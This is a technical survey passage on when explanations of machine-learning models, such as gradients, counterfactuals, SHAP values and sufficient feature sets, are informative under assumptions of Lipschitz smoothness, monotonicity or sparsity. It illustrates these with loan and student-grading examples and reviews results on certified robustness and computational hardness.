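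Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative under both bounds by reflecting models. Suppose that the gradient is not zero, that all the sample points happen to fall close to x0 in roughly the uphill direction, and that every coin flip gives the label −1. Every model with the reported gradient rises towards these points. Reflecting such a model about its value at x0 produces a model that falls towards them, so it matches the labels better. The reflected model has the same output at x0 and obeys the same two bounds, so it was plausible before the gradient was reported, but the gradient rules it out. When the gradient is zero, a model that slopes gently downhill can be used instead of the reflected one. The proof needs the bound on the gradient's size only to keep the complexity finite, since the outputs have no fixed range here.

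### From straight lines to no information

As β grows from zero, the class expands from straight lines, for which the gradient is fully informative, to all differentiable functions, for which it is uninformative. The table shows the cases in between. As in the first section, the model is f(x) = x on the interval from −1 to 1, x0 is 0, the gradient is 1, and there is one sample point. The receiver knows β and knows beforehand that all slopes lie between −1 and 1.

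| β | Complexity before the gradient | After the gradient | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.407 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.490 | 2% |
| no limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

For β of 2 or more, the complexity after the gradient is 1/2 − 1/β + 2/(3β²). Half the time, the coin matches the direction of the reported slope, and a plausible model can follow the line. The other half, the model's slope must first reverse, which leaves its output 2/β short of what it could otherwise reach if the sample point is far enough away. This shortfall is small when β is large, but it is never zero.

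Every finite β in the table therefore makes the gradient informative, including β = 100, where it removes only 2 per cent of the complexity. Günther and colleagues do not determine which values of β allow useful explanations in practice. They also warn that classes with low curvature can still be complex, and cite Srinivas and colleagues (2022), who trained accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

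The result for polynomials of bounded degree and bounded coefficients follows from the same proposition. On a bounded input space, each term has a bounded slope and curvature, so some L and some β hold for the whole class. With one feature between −1 and 1 and coefficients of at most 1, degree 3 gives β = 2 + 6 = 8, and degree 10 gives β = 330. A β of 330 allows an error of 6.6 at a distance of 0.2, but the curvature can reach 330 only at the edge of the interval. At a distance of 0.2 from x0 = 0, the terms that the gradient leaves undetermined add up to less than 0.2² + 0.2³ + …, or 0.05. A receiver who knows the bounds on the degree and coefficients can therefore limit the error much more tightly than one who knows only β.

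Günther and colleagues state this result for every polynomial in the class, but it has an exception. If the prediction at x0 is the highest or lowest that the class allows, it can identify the polynomial by itself, in which case the gradient adds no information. For example, among straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, only 1 + x has an output of 1.5 at x0 = 0.5.

### Building networks with a known Lipschitz constant

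According to Brau and colleagues, every feed-forward neural network made of standard layers has some Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, which is typically far too high to be useful. Researchers therefore design networks in which this product is small from the start.

Most layers multiply their input by a matrix, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so its constant is 1. The usual functions between layers also have a constant of 1, so a network built only from these steps has a constant of at most 1. Some developers add a training penalty that pushes the matrices towards orthogonality, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal. Others compute each matrix with a formula that always produces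 an orthogonal one, or restrict each training step so that the matrix stays orthogonal.

A constant of L = 1 is informative only if we know how large the scores are. Dividing a model's scores by 100 also divides L by 100, so the balls stay the same size. Brau and colleagues point out that a network with L = 1 can offer correct guarantees with radii close to zero. To get useful radii, the developer must also train the network to keep the winning class's score well ahead of the others. With more than two classes, the guaranteed radius is this lead divided by L√2.

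### Gradients of networks with L = 1

*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2023) tests how well gradients explain such networks. The networks it tests have orthogonal layers and an activation function that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. The training objective rewards a large difference between the average scores of the two classes and penalises every training point whose score is on the wrong side of zero or too close to it.

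The paper proves that this objective gives the gradient a definite meaning. If the two classes do not overlap and the network minimises the objective exactly with a small enough margin, the nearest point on the decision boundary is

x0 − f(x0) · ∇f(x0).

Dividing the loan model's score by √5 gives the model a Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing any decision. The declined applicant then scores −0.894, and the gradient is (0.894, 0.447). The formula gives an income of $48,000 and savings of $24,000, which is the strong counterfactual from the first section. For these ideal networks, a gradient and a score together guarantee the label throughout a ball.

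Real networks only approximate this ideal, so Serrurier and colleagues compared constrained networks with ordinary ones of similar design. One test replaces pixels with random noise and measures how well the fall in the score correlates with the importance that the explanation gave those pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, plain gradients reached a correlation of 0.240 for the constrained network, which is still low, and 0.004 for the ordinary one. The constrained network's gradients also varied less between similar images. However, Grad-CAM, which highlights whole regions of an image, did slightly better on the ordinary ImageNet network.

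The gradients also matched human judgement. Serrurier and colleagues used a dataset that records which parts of ImageNet photographs people consider important, and compared their networks with more than 100 others. The constrained networks matched people's judgements most closely, even more closely than a network that one of the co-authors had earlier helped to train specifically to match them. This is weaker evidence than the correlation test because, as Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation can look sensible to people without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

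The constraint also made the network less accurate and slower to train. The constrained network classified 67 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the ordinary one. Doubling its size raised its accuracy to 70 per cent. On the easier task of telling cats from dogs, it scored 96 per cent and the ordinary network 98 per cent. Training took three to six times as long. Training has since become less demanding for some designs, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports only a limited overhead for networks that label every pixel of an image.

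Günther and colleagues' result for gradients still does not cover these networks. Sorting two values creates a kink where they are equal, and the gradient jumps there, so no finite β exists. The same is true of activation functions that take absolute values, which some newer designs use. For these networks, a known L guarantees only the ball around a counterfactual or a prediction. The evidence that their gradients behave well comes from the training objective and from experiments.

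### What larger guarantees cost in accuracy

Recent work reports each network's accuracy on test images and its certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and whose label is guaranteed to stay the same within a given radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with L = 1 and up to two billion parameters, and compared them on ImageNet with two earlier designs, LiResNet (2023) and BRONet (2025).

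| Network | Parameters | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt is 18 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network in Serrurier and colleagues' comparison, although it has about 80 times as many parameters. It is also less accurate than their constrained network. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues tune their networks for guarantees at a fixed radius. Tuning for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 16 points, and they can then guarantee a correct label for fewer than one in four photographs.

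Both radii are small for images. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of 3,072 numbers each, sorted into ten classes. A change of size 36/255, spread evenly over a picture's numbers, moves each by less than one of its 255 brightness steps. With the help of generated training images, Hu and colleagues classify 92.7 per cent of the pictures correctly on this easier task. They certify 81.7 per cent at radius 36/255 and 55.8 per cent at three times that radius.

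A low Lipschitz constant does not by itself cause a network to make mistakes. Serrurier and colleagues note that if a gap separates the two classes, a suitable function with L = 1 can classify every point correctly. Brau and colleagues say that some of these architectures can approximate any function with L = 1 and a single output as closely as desired. Much of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from limited data and imperfect training. More data helps, but slowly. In one study of CIFAR-10 that they cite, doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 per cent. All these figures are for images, so a bank cannot use them to work out how much accuracy it would lose on a table of ten features.

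In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the attention layers multiply the input by weights that also depend on the input, so the rate of change has no upper limit as inputs grow. Researchers have replaced attention with variants that do have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

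### Smoothing an existing model

A developer who already has a model can smooth it instead of building a new one. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and combines the results. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average output has

L ≤ 0.80/σ and β ≤ 0.97/σ².

These bounds hold for any original model, even a very deep decision tree. A smoothed model therefore satisfies both assumptions, unlike the networks with kinks, and its gradients are informative. With σ = 0.25, β is at most about 15.5, and a receiver who uses the gradient to predict the model's output 0.2 away is off by at most 0.31. With σ = 1, the error is at most 0.02, but the smoothed model averages over applicants who differ by much more than 0.2.

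The bank also has to make its decisions with the smoothed model, because otherwise the explanation would describe a model that nobody uses. Each decision then takes more computation. Brau and colleagues explain that the software can't compute the average exactly and has to estimate it from many runs, so the resulting guarantees hold only with a certain level of confidence.

### Smoothing over hidden features

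Some explanations pick out a few features as sufficient for the prediction. The receiver will then expect the label to stay the same when the model is also given the other features. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show that it can change. An image classifier recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranked highest, with the rest blanked out. When they restored one more small patch, the label changed to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

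Checking every combination of revealed features is impossible for most models, because n hidden features allow 2ⁿ combinations. Xue and colleagues instead limit how much each feature can affect the output. Their method makes many copies of the input, keeping each feature in a copy with probability λ and setting it to zero otherwise. It then averages the classifier's outputs over the copies. Each feature is present in only a fraction λ of the copies, so revealing it can change the probability of any class by at most λ. The averaged classifier is therefore Lipschitz in the number of features revealed, with constant λ.

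Revealing a feature can lower the leading class by λ and raise the runner-up by λ. The label is therefore safe as long as the number of added features stays below

(probability of the leading class − probability of the runner-up) / (2λ).

Suppose the selected features give "goldfish" a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1. With λ = 1/4 the formula gives 1.4, so the receiver can add any one feature without changing the label. With λ = 1/8 it gives 2.8, so the receiver can add any two. The same formula limits how many unselected features the receiver can remove from the complete input without changing the label.

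Ordinary noise would not work here because, as Xue and colleagues show, adding it to the pattern of hidden and visible features turns some of the pattern's zeros into other values. The model then receives part of a feature that the explanation is supposed to leave out.

The guarantee also covers changes in a feature's value. Copies that hide an applicant's income give the same output whatever the income is, so no change in income can move the probability of approval by more than λ. An applicant who expects a few of her details to change, even by a lot, could use this guarantee. It reveals little about randomly chosen applicants, because they usually differ from her in more than a few features.

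This protection restricts what the model can do. Since the two probabilities differ by at most 1, a guarantee against r added features requires λ to be at most 1/(2r). For ten features, the classifier must work from copies that keep only a twentieth of the input. That may be feasible for a photograph, where neighbouring patches share much of their information, but a loan model with λ = 1/20 could hardly respond to income. Xue and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy for their image and language models. However, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, describes the earlier methods as relying on heavy smoothing and often giving conservative guarantees. It reports a better balance between accuracy and stability with mild smoothing.

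## Assuming the model is monotone

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a model's output can change. Monotonicity puts no limit on the speed and restricts only the direction of change:

if x(j) ≤ y(j) for every feature j, then f(x) ≤ f(y).

The loan model is monotone because its score rises with both income and savings. When a feature such as debt should lower the score, the developer can reverse its sign. The output of a monotone model may jump, so decision trees of any depth can be monotone even though they have no Lipschitz constant.

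People often assume monotonicity without noticing. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues point out that the 32-year-old whom the bank advises to raise her balance to $14,000 will assume that $15,000 would also work, although the counterfactual alone doesn't guarantee this.

### What one counterfactual settles

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use a small model that grades students. It takes four marks between 0 and 10, for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R), which counts as 0 if the student skips it. The score is

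max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R).

An A requires a score of at least 9, a B at least 7, a C at least 5, a D at least 4 and an E at least 2.

A student with the marks (5, 5, 5, 0) scores 5 and gets a C. Suppose the student receives the weak counterfactual (5, 9, 5, 0), which scores 7.4 and gets a B. If the student knows that the model is monotone, they can infer that anyone with at least 5 in the quiz, 9 in the exam and 5 in the homework gets at least a B, whatever their project mark. These combinations make up 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, or 2.5 per cent, of the space of possible marks. If the model could be any function, the student would learn the grade only for (5, 9, 5, 0).

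The model gives a B or better on about 42 per cent of the mark space, so most of that region remains unknown. A counterfactual closer to the decision boundary would settle more of it. An exam mark of 8.4 is already enough for a B, and (5, 8.4, 5, 0) settles 4 per cent of the space. With a Lipschitz constant, a counterfactual closer to the boundary settles less, because the guaranteed ball shrinks as the score approaches the threshold. If the model is monotone, the developer also doesn't have to disclose the score at the counterfactual or choose a scale for each feature.

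The region shrinks as features are added, but more slowly than a ball does. If ten features are independent and the counterfactual lies at the median of each, about one applicant in a thousand is at least as high as the counterfactual on all ten. The ball of radius 0.2 in the previous section contained about one applicant in four million.

### Which explanations become informative

Weak counterfactuals are informative over the class of all monotone functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Suppose the bank declines x0 and approves xC, and a positive share of the population is at least as high as xC on every feature. The argument for Lipschitz models then applies, with the region these people occupy in place of the ball around xC. The argument requires a plausible model that declines everyone, and a model that gives everyone x0's score qualifies because it is monotone. The counterfactual therefore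 lowers the complexity for every sample size.

In the student example, if we consider only the labels, with +1 for a B or better and −1 for anything lower, the complexity for one sample point falls from 1 to 0.975. The reduction equals the share of the mark space where the counterfactual determines the label.

For someone with a positive label, the same argument applies to the region below the counterfactual, which may contain nobody. For example, the region below (5, 5, 5, 0) contains only students who skipped the project or got 0 for it, because no project mark is lower than 0.

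Gradients remain uninformative, even if the model is differentiable as well as monotone. The receiver already knows that no entry of the gradient is negative, and the following construction shows that its size reveals nothing more. Let g be any plausible model, s the prediction at x0, and v the reported gradient. We first replace each output y of g by

φ(y) = s + (y − s)³ / ((y − s)² + ε²).

This function is increasing, never differs from y by more than ε/2, and is flat at y = s. The new model φ(g(x)) is therefore still monotone, and its gradient at x0 is zero. Then we add

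δ · tanh( v · (x − x0) / δ ).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. The added term therefore never exceeds δ in size, never falls when a feature increases, and has gradient v at x0. The resulting model is monotone, has the right prediction and gradient, and stays within ε/2 + δ of g. If its outputs leave the allowed range, we can first shrink g's outputs slightly towards s. Since ε and δ can be as small as we like, the remaining models match random labels as well as before.

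For example, suppose the model is the line y = x, with x0 = 0 and a reported slope of 50. With ε and δ both equal to 0.01, the altered model has slope 50 at x0 but stays within 0.015 of the line. The only exception to the argument is a prediction at the top or bottom of the allowed range, where every plausible gradient is zero, so the explanation is trivial.

Imperfect anchors do benefit from monotonicity. Over trees of unlimited depth they were uninformative because a model could place its exceptions in tiny boxes around the sample points. In a monotone model, one exception forces others. Consider the rule "income at most $40,000", under which the bank declines 90 per cent of applicants. If the bank approved one of them, it would also have to approve everyone else in the box who earns and has saved at least as much. It must therefore decline any applicant for whom this group makes up more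 than a tenth of the box. If income and savings are independent within the box, we can conclude that about 67 per cent of the people in it are declined. The prediction alone already tells us this for those with savings of at most $20,000, but the anchor adds many others.

SHAP values also become informative if the outputs are bounded and the prediction differs from the average. The declined applicant's score of −2 and SHAP values of −2 and −1 imply that the average score is 1. Suppose no score can exceed 20. Before the explanation, a monotone model that gives everyone −2 was plausible. But if someone at least as well off as 99 per cent of applicants on both features scored −2, those applicants would all score −2 or less, and the average would be negative. The SHAP values therefore rule out a score of −2 or less for anyone this well off.

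### Models that are monotone in only some features

Suppose the receiver doesn't know that the model is monotone, but the counterfactual comes with a guarantee along one feature. For example, the student might learn that raising the exam mark alone from (5, 9, 5, 0) keeps the B. Günther and colleagues prove that this guarantee doesn't make the explanation informative over the class of all continuous functions, because it covers only a line, which a random sample misses. Full monotonicity also applies when several features are raised one after another, so its guarantee covers a whole region.

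Many real models can be assumed monotone in only some of their features. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) describes datasets that researchers commonly use to test monotone models. In COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, only 4 of 13 features have a known direction, compared with 5 of 28 in a loan-default dataset and 8 of 280 in a dataset of blog posts.

The bank might be able to guarantee that its model is monotone in income and balance but not in age. The 32-year-old's counterfactual then covers everyone of that age with at least the suggested income and balance. These people make up a positive share of the population if age is recorded in whole years. If age is recorded exactly, their share is zero and the counterfactual is again uninformative, because a plausible model could approve them within an age interval so small that it contains no sample point.

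A Lipschitz bound on the remaining features solves this problem. Suppose the suggested point scores 0.4 and the score changes by at most 0.05 per year of age. The bank must then approve anyone with at least the suggested income and balance whose age is less than eight years from the suggested age. The applicant's two extra years are within this limit.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer defines the features. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proves that every smooth function is the sum of an increasing function and a decreasing one. A model that receives each feature together with its negative can therefore be monotone in all its inputs and still compute any smooth function. Raising a feature lowers its negative, so a counterfactual again shows the model's output at only one point. Age and years left until retirement are a more realistic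 pair with the same problem.

### Which features were enough

Marques-Silva and colleagues compute two kinds of explanation, each a set of features. An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the other features stay fixed. Both must be minimal, meaning that no feature in the set is superfluous.

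A student with the marks (10, 10, 5, 0) scores 9.5 and gets an A. The quiz and exam contribute 3 + 6 = 9 by themselves, so {quiz, exam} is an abductive explanation. The student would lose the A with a zero in either, so {quiz} and {exam} are contrastive explanations.

In general, these sets are hard to find. Confirming that the quiz and exam are sufficient means ruling out every combination of homework and project marks that would change the grade. With whole-number marks there are 121 combinations for two free features and more than 10²⁰ for twenty, and an arbitrary model could give a different grade for just one of them. Access to the inside of the model doesn't remove the difficulty, because a neural network can encode a logical formula so that its output changes only for inputs that satisfy the formula. No known efficient algorithm can decide whether such an input exists. *Unifying Formal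 Explanations* (2026) uses such encodings to prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds minimal contrastive sets for all neural networks or tree ensembles, even when the alternative feature values come from a given dataset.

For a monotone model, two runs are enough to check whether fixing a set of features guarantees the grade. The algorithm findAXp, by Marques-Silva and colleagues, starts with two copies of the student's marks. It then frees one feature at a time by setting it to its lowest value in one copy and its highest value in the other, and runs the model on both. If the two grades agree, every student whose marks lie between the copies gets the same grade, so the feature can stay free. If they differ, the algorithm restores the feature's original value in both copies and adds it to the explanation.

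| Feature freed | Lower copy | Upper copy | Grades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | (10, 10, 5, 0) | C and A | needed |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | (10, 10, 5, 0) | E and A | needed |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | (10, 10, 10, 0) | A and A | not needed |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A and A | not needed |

The algorithm runs the model eight times for four features and needs no access to the model's internals. A companion algorithm finds a contrastive explanation with the same number of runs. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time. For this student, it returns {exam}.

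An abductive explanation fixes features at exact values, which almost nobody else shares if the features are continuous. Monotonicity lets the receiver replace "equal to" with "at least". For example, a student with the marks (8, 9, 5, 0) scores 8.3, which earns the label "B or better" if we treat those grades as one label. findAXp keeps the quiz and exam marks and drops the homework and project marks. Anyone with at least 8 in the quiz and 9 in the exam therefore gets a B or better. This rule is a perfect anchor, and it covers 2 per cent of the mark space. Without the explanation, monotonicity would have guaranteed the label for only 1 per cent, because the receiver would not have known that the homework mark was unnecessary.

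Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their software with Anchor, the original program for finding anchors, on two small monotone models. For a model of bankruptcy risk, their software needed 24 runs of the model per explanation, while Anchor needed 1,217 on average. For a model of diabetes, theirs needed 16 and Anchor 2,967. Their explanations contained about as many features as Anchor's. Anchor's rule had exceptions somewhere in the feature space for 64 per cent of the bankruptcy cases and 19 per cent of the diabetes cases. Those rules can still be valid anchors, since an anchor only needs high precision and the exceptions may lie where no real cases occur. But if the model is monotone, a receiver who wants a perfect anchor can get one with far less computation than Anchor uses.

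### The smallest explanation

The order in which findAXp frees the features can affect the result. A student with the marks (10, 10, 5, 10) would get an A for the project alone or for the quiz and exam together. If the algorithm frees the quiz first and the project last, it returns {project}. In the reverse order, it returns {quiz, exam}. Both sets are minimal, but {project} has fewer features.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than finding a minimal one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest set is easy for a single weighted sum with a threshold, but NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks with several layers. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that for neural networks, even a rough approximation is hard.

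This difficulty remains when the model is monotone. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) note in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that the hardness proof for trees uses only a monotone tree. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in a survey of such results, cite a proof that the problem is also hard for monotone neural networks, even when the search is limited to sets of at most k features. The search time probably has to grow as a power of the number of features, with an exponent that increases with k.

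This need not matter for data with few features, since checking a set takes only two runs of the model. With 28 features, there are 3,276 sets of three, and checking them all takes 6,552 runs. With 280 features, there are about 14 billion sets of five, and checking them all would take about 28 billion runs.

Contrastive explanations are easier in this respect. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, define an optimal counterfactual as one that changes as few features as possible, and ask how many runs of a monotone model it takes to find one. The obvious method tries every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on. Monotonicity already helps here, because for each feature only the most extreme value needs testing. If d is the number of features and Δ the number that have to change, the method takes roughly d^Δ runs. The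 algorithm of Blanc and colleagues takes

S^O(Δ) · log d

runs, where the exponent O(Δ) is at most a constant times Δ. S is the model's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features that could each reverse the label by themselves at any one input. It can be much smaller than d.

Suppose a model has 1,000 yes-or-no features, all currently "no", and a single unknown feature decides the label. Testing them one at a time can take 1,000 runs. Switching 500 of them to "yes" at once is faster. If the label changes, the deciding feature is among those 500; otherwise it is among the rest. Halving the group each time finds it in about ten runs. In a model that isn't monotone, another of the 500 features could cancel the deciding feature's effect.

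The full algorithm works on a decision tree equivalent to the model, but builds only the parts it needs. It follows x0's path through the tree, and then the paths reached by changing a few answers. For monotone models, Blanc and colleagues bound the depth of this tree in terms of S, regardless of the number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. For a loan model with ten features, the improvement hardly matters, since the obvious method needs at most 55 runs to find a counterfactual that changes two of them.

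### Allowing some exceptions

A set of features that guarantees the label may be too large to be useful. Arenas and colleagues therefore study sets that preserve the label for at least a share δ of the possible inputs, assuming all features are yes-or-no and every combination is equally likely. Such a set is an anchor with precision of at least δ.

For ordinary decision trees, removing one feature at a time can fail to find a minimal set. In an example from Arenas and colleagues with three features and δ = 5/8, fixing all three or none reaches the required share, but fixing any two does not. The method therefore keeps all three, although none needs to be fixed. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds minimal sets for all decision trees.

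This cannot happen if the tree is monotone. For an approved applicant, freeing a feature whose value is "no" can only increase the share of approvals, and freeing one whose value is "yes" can only reduce it. If the applicant's set contains a "no", the algorithm can safely remove it. If the set contains only "yes" values and some smaller part of it would be enough, adding features back to that part cannot lower the share of approvals, so the algorithm can remove at least one feature from the full set on its own. The algorithm is efficient whenever the software can quickly count how many inputs the model approves, as it can for monotone trees. No quick way to count them is known for neural networks in general, though software could estimate the share by sampling.

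### Whether SHAP respects monotonicity

If we raise a student's exam mark and keep the other marks fixed, the exam's SHAP value cannot fall. This is because the averages in the SHAP formula that include the student's exam mark stay the same or rise, while those that leave it out do not change.

Comparisons between students are less reliable. Suppose the score is the higher of the exam and project marks, and the two marks are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10. A student with 8 in the exam and 0 in the project has a SHAP value of 2.27 for the exam. A student with 9 in the exam and 10 in the project has a value of only 1.19, because the project mark alone gives the top score. A plot of SHAP values against exam marks can therefore fall in places even though a better exam mark never lowers the score. Günther and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, using a heart disease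 model that isn't monotone in age. The SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, but the predicted risk for the patient in question would fall with age.

*Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) examines two other attribution methods on monotone models, baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients. Baseline Shapley values fill in missing features from one fixed reference person instead of from random people. They work well if the only requirement is that raising a feature never lowers the output. *Explaining Risks* (2025) gives the corresponding guarantee that a feature's share is not negative if adding the feature never lowers the value of any subset. Lenders may also want some features to count more than others, such as a payment 90 days late more than one 30 days late. For a strong form of this requirement, *Can I Trust the Explanations?* finds integrated gradients more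 reasonable, but they need a differentiable model, which excludes trees. Neither method satisfies all the monotonicity requirements in that paper.

"Strong monotonicity" in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) is a requirement on attribution methods, not an assumption that a model is monotone. If one model everywhere rises at least as fast as another in some feature, the method should give that feature at least as large a share in the first model as in the second. We can test a method against this requirement without knowing whether a particular bank's model is monotone in the features that matter to an applicant.

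### Monotone models in lending

Lenders in the United States have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and often do so with standard phrases called reason codes, such as "income too low". If the model isn't monotone in income, an applicant who responds by earning more could end up with a lower score. Monotonicity rules this out, though it doesn't guarantee that a higher income would be enough for approval. A contrastive explanation shows which features could reverse the decision if they changed.

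*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measures how much accuracy lenders lose by imposing monotonicity constraints. It compares constrained and unconstrained gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees, on five public datasets with three software libraries. The measure of accuracy, AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and about 2.9 per cent. The loss was typically below 0.2 per cent on large datasets and highest, at 2 to 3 per cent, on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many features.

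Koklev constrained only features with a clear and widely accepted direction of effect. The small loss in predictive performance therefore applies to partly monotone models, whose counterfactuals come with weaker guarantees than those of fully monotone models.

Developers can also build monotone neural networks. The basic method is to allow only non-negative weights and increasing functions between the layers, since combining increasing functions always gives another increasing function, but these restrictions can exclude useful monotone functions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a network with several branches, each of which takes the maximum of several non-negatively weighted sums and passes it through a small monotone network. The output is the minimum over the branches. The paper proves that this design is always monotone and is a universal approximator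 of monotone functions, so the architecture itself need not reduce accuracy when the true relationship is monotone.

Krasnov and colleagues use a network with a learnable curve on each connection. A curve rises if each of its coefficients is larger than the one before. The network learns the logarithms of these increases, so the increases are always positive and ordinary training methods work. On COMPAS, the network classified 69.6 per cent of cases correctly, against 69.5 per cent for Smooth Min-Max, a leading monotone design. On a heart-disease dataset, it reached 89.6 per cent, against 91.3 per cent for a variant of that design.

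These figures compare monotone networks only with each other, so they don't show how the constraint affects accuracy. Krasnov and colleagues did compare their network with an unconstrained version, on artificial data from monotone polynomials. With four features, the median squared error was 0.01 for the monotone network and 105 for the unconstrained one, which overfitted badly. So the constraint can improve accuracy when the true relationship is monotone, but this experiment doesn't show how much accuracy is lost when it isn't.

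## Assuming few features or few interactions

Smoothness and monotonicity limit how the output responds to a feature, while sparsity limits how many features it responds to. For example, a bank's model is sparse if it receives 1,000 features but uses only five. An explanation that lists five features does not show that the model is sparse, because LIME can return such a list for any model. Users often want a short list because people cannot take in a long one, but if the model depends on all 1,000 features, the list is only a summary and may be misleading.

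For example, suppose the features are independent yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. Five of them each move the score up or down by 1 point, and the other 995 each move it by 0.1. An explanation that lists the five strongest features is correct about all five. But those five contribute a variance of 5 to the score, while the 995 weak features contribute 995 × 0.01, or 9.95. The list accounts for only about a third of the variation, so two applicants who agree on all five features can easily get different decisions, which would be impossible if the model used only those five.

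### What sparsity settles

Knowing that the model is sparse does not always make an explanation informative. Suppose the receiver knows that the model uses only one of the 1,000 features, that its outputs lie between −1 and 1, and that it outputs 1 at x0. The explanation then identifies the feature.

If the features are yes-or-no answers, this is informative. With two sample points, at least one of the 1,000 features almost certainly lets the model match whatever labels the coin gives, so the complexity is practically 1 before the explanation. Learning the feature tells the receiver that everyone who shares x0's answer gets an output of 1 and that everyone else gets the same output as each other, which reduces the complexity to 3/8.

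If the features are continuous and the model can change abruptly, the complexity is 1 both before and after the explanation. No two sample points have the same value of the named feature, so a function of that feature alone can match any labels.

Sparsity is much more useful when combined with a limit on how fast the model changes. With ten features, the guarantee from a Lipschitz constant covered a ball of radius 0.2 around a counterfactual, which contained only about one applicant in four million. If the receiver also knows that the model uses only two particular features, the other eight can take any value, and the guarantee covers about one applicant in eight.

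### How many queries it takes to find the features

There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five features out of 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 43 bits of information (log2 of that number). If each run of the model gave the answer to one yes-or-no question, no method could reliably find the five features in fewer than 43 runs. The minimum would rise to 1,000 runs if any subset of the features could be the relevant one.

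Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, apply this reasoning to LIME and to KernelSHAP, a common program for estimating SHAP values. Both methods mask random sets of features, which means replacing them with baseline values, and run the model on the result. The analysis assumes that each of these queries returns

Y = z1Φ1 + … + zdΦd + noise,

where zj is 1 if feature j is visible and 0 if it is masked. Only k of the effects Φ1 to Φd differ from zero, and the task is to find out which. If the noise is Gaussian with variance N, and the sum of the visible effects has variance V given what the receiver believes beforehand, one query supplies at most

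½ · log2(1 + V/N) bits.

When V and N are equal, this is half a bit, so finding five features out of 1,000 takes at least 86 queries. When the noise has ten times the variance of the effects, it takes at least about 620. Estimating all 1,000 effects to within a hundredth of their maximum size takes about 6,600 bits, or more than 13,000 queries at half a bit each.

The capacity is the most information that a query can supply, however the masks are chosen. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if an explanation requires more bits per query than this, the chance of naming the right set after T queries is at most e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, regardless of the masks or the amount of computation used. They also state a converse, that below capacity, a method that tries every possible set and keeps the one that fits best will succeed with a probability approaching 1.

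The number of bits gives a reliable minimum, but reaching it does not guarantee success, because a query also supplies information about how large the effects are, which does not help to locate them. In their main experiment, two of 12 features matter, and choosing among the 66 possible pairs takes about 6 bits. A query that shows every feature supplies 3.8 bits, so two queries at that rate would supply enough bits. They would still not be enough to identify the pair, because across two masks a feature can follow only four patterns of visible and masked. Some of the 12 features must share a pattern, and no method could tell them apart. Giving each feature its own pattern takes at least four masks.

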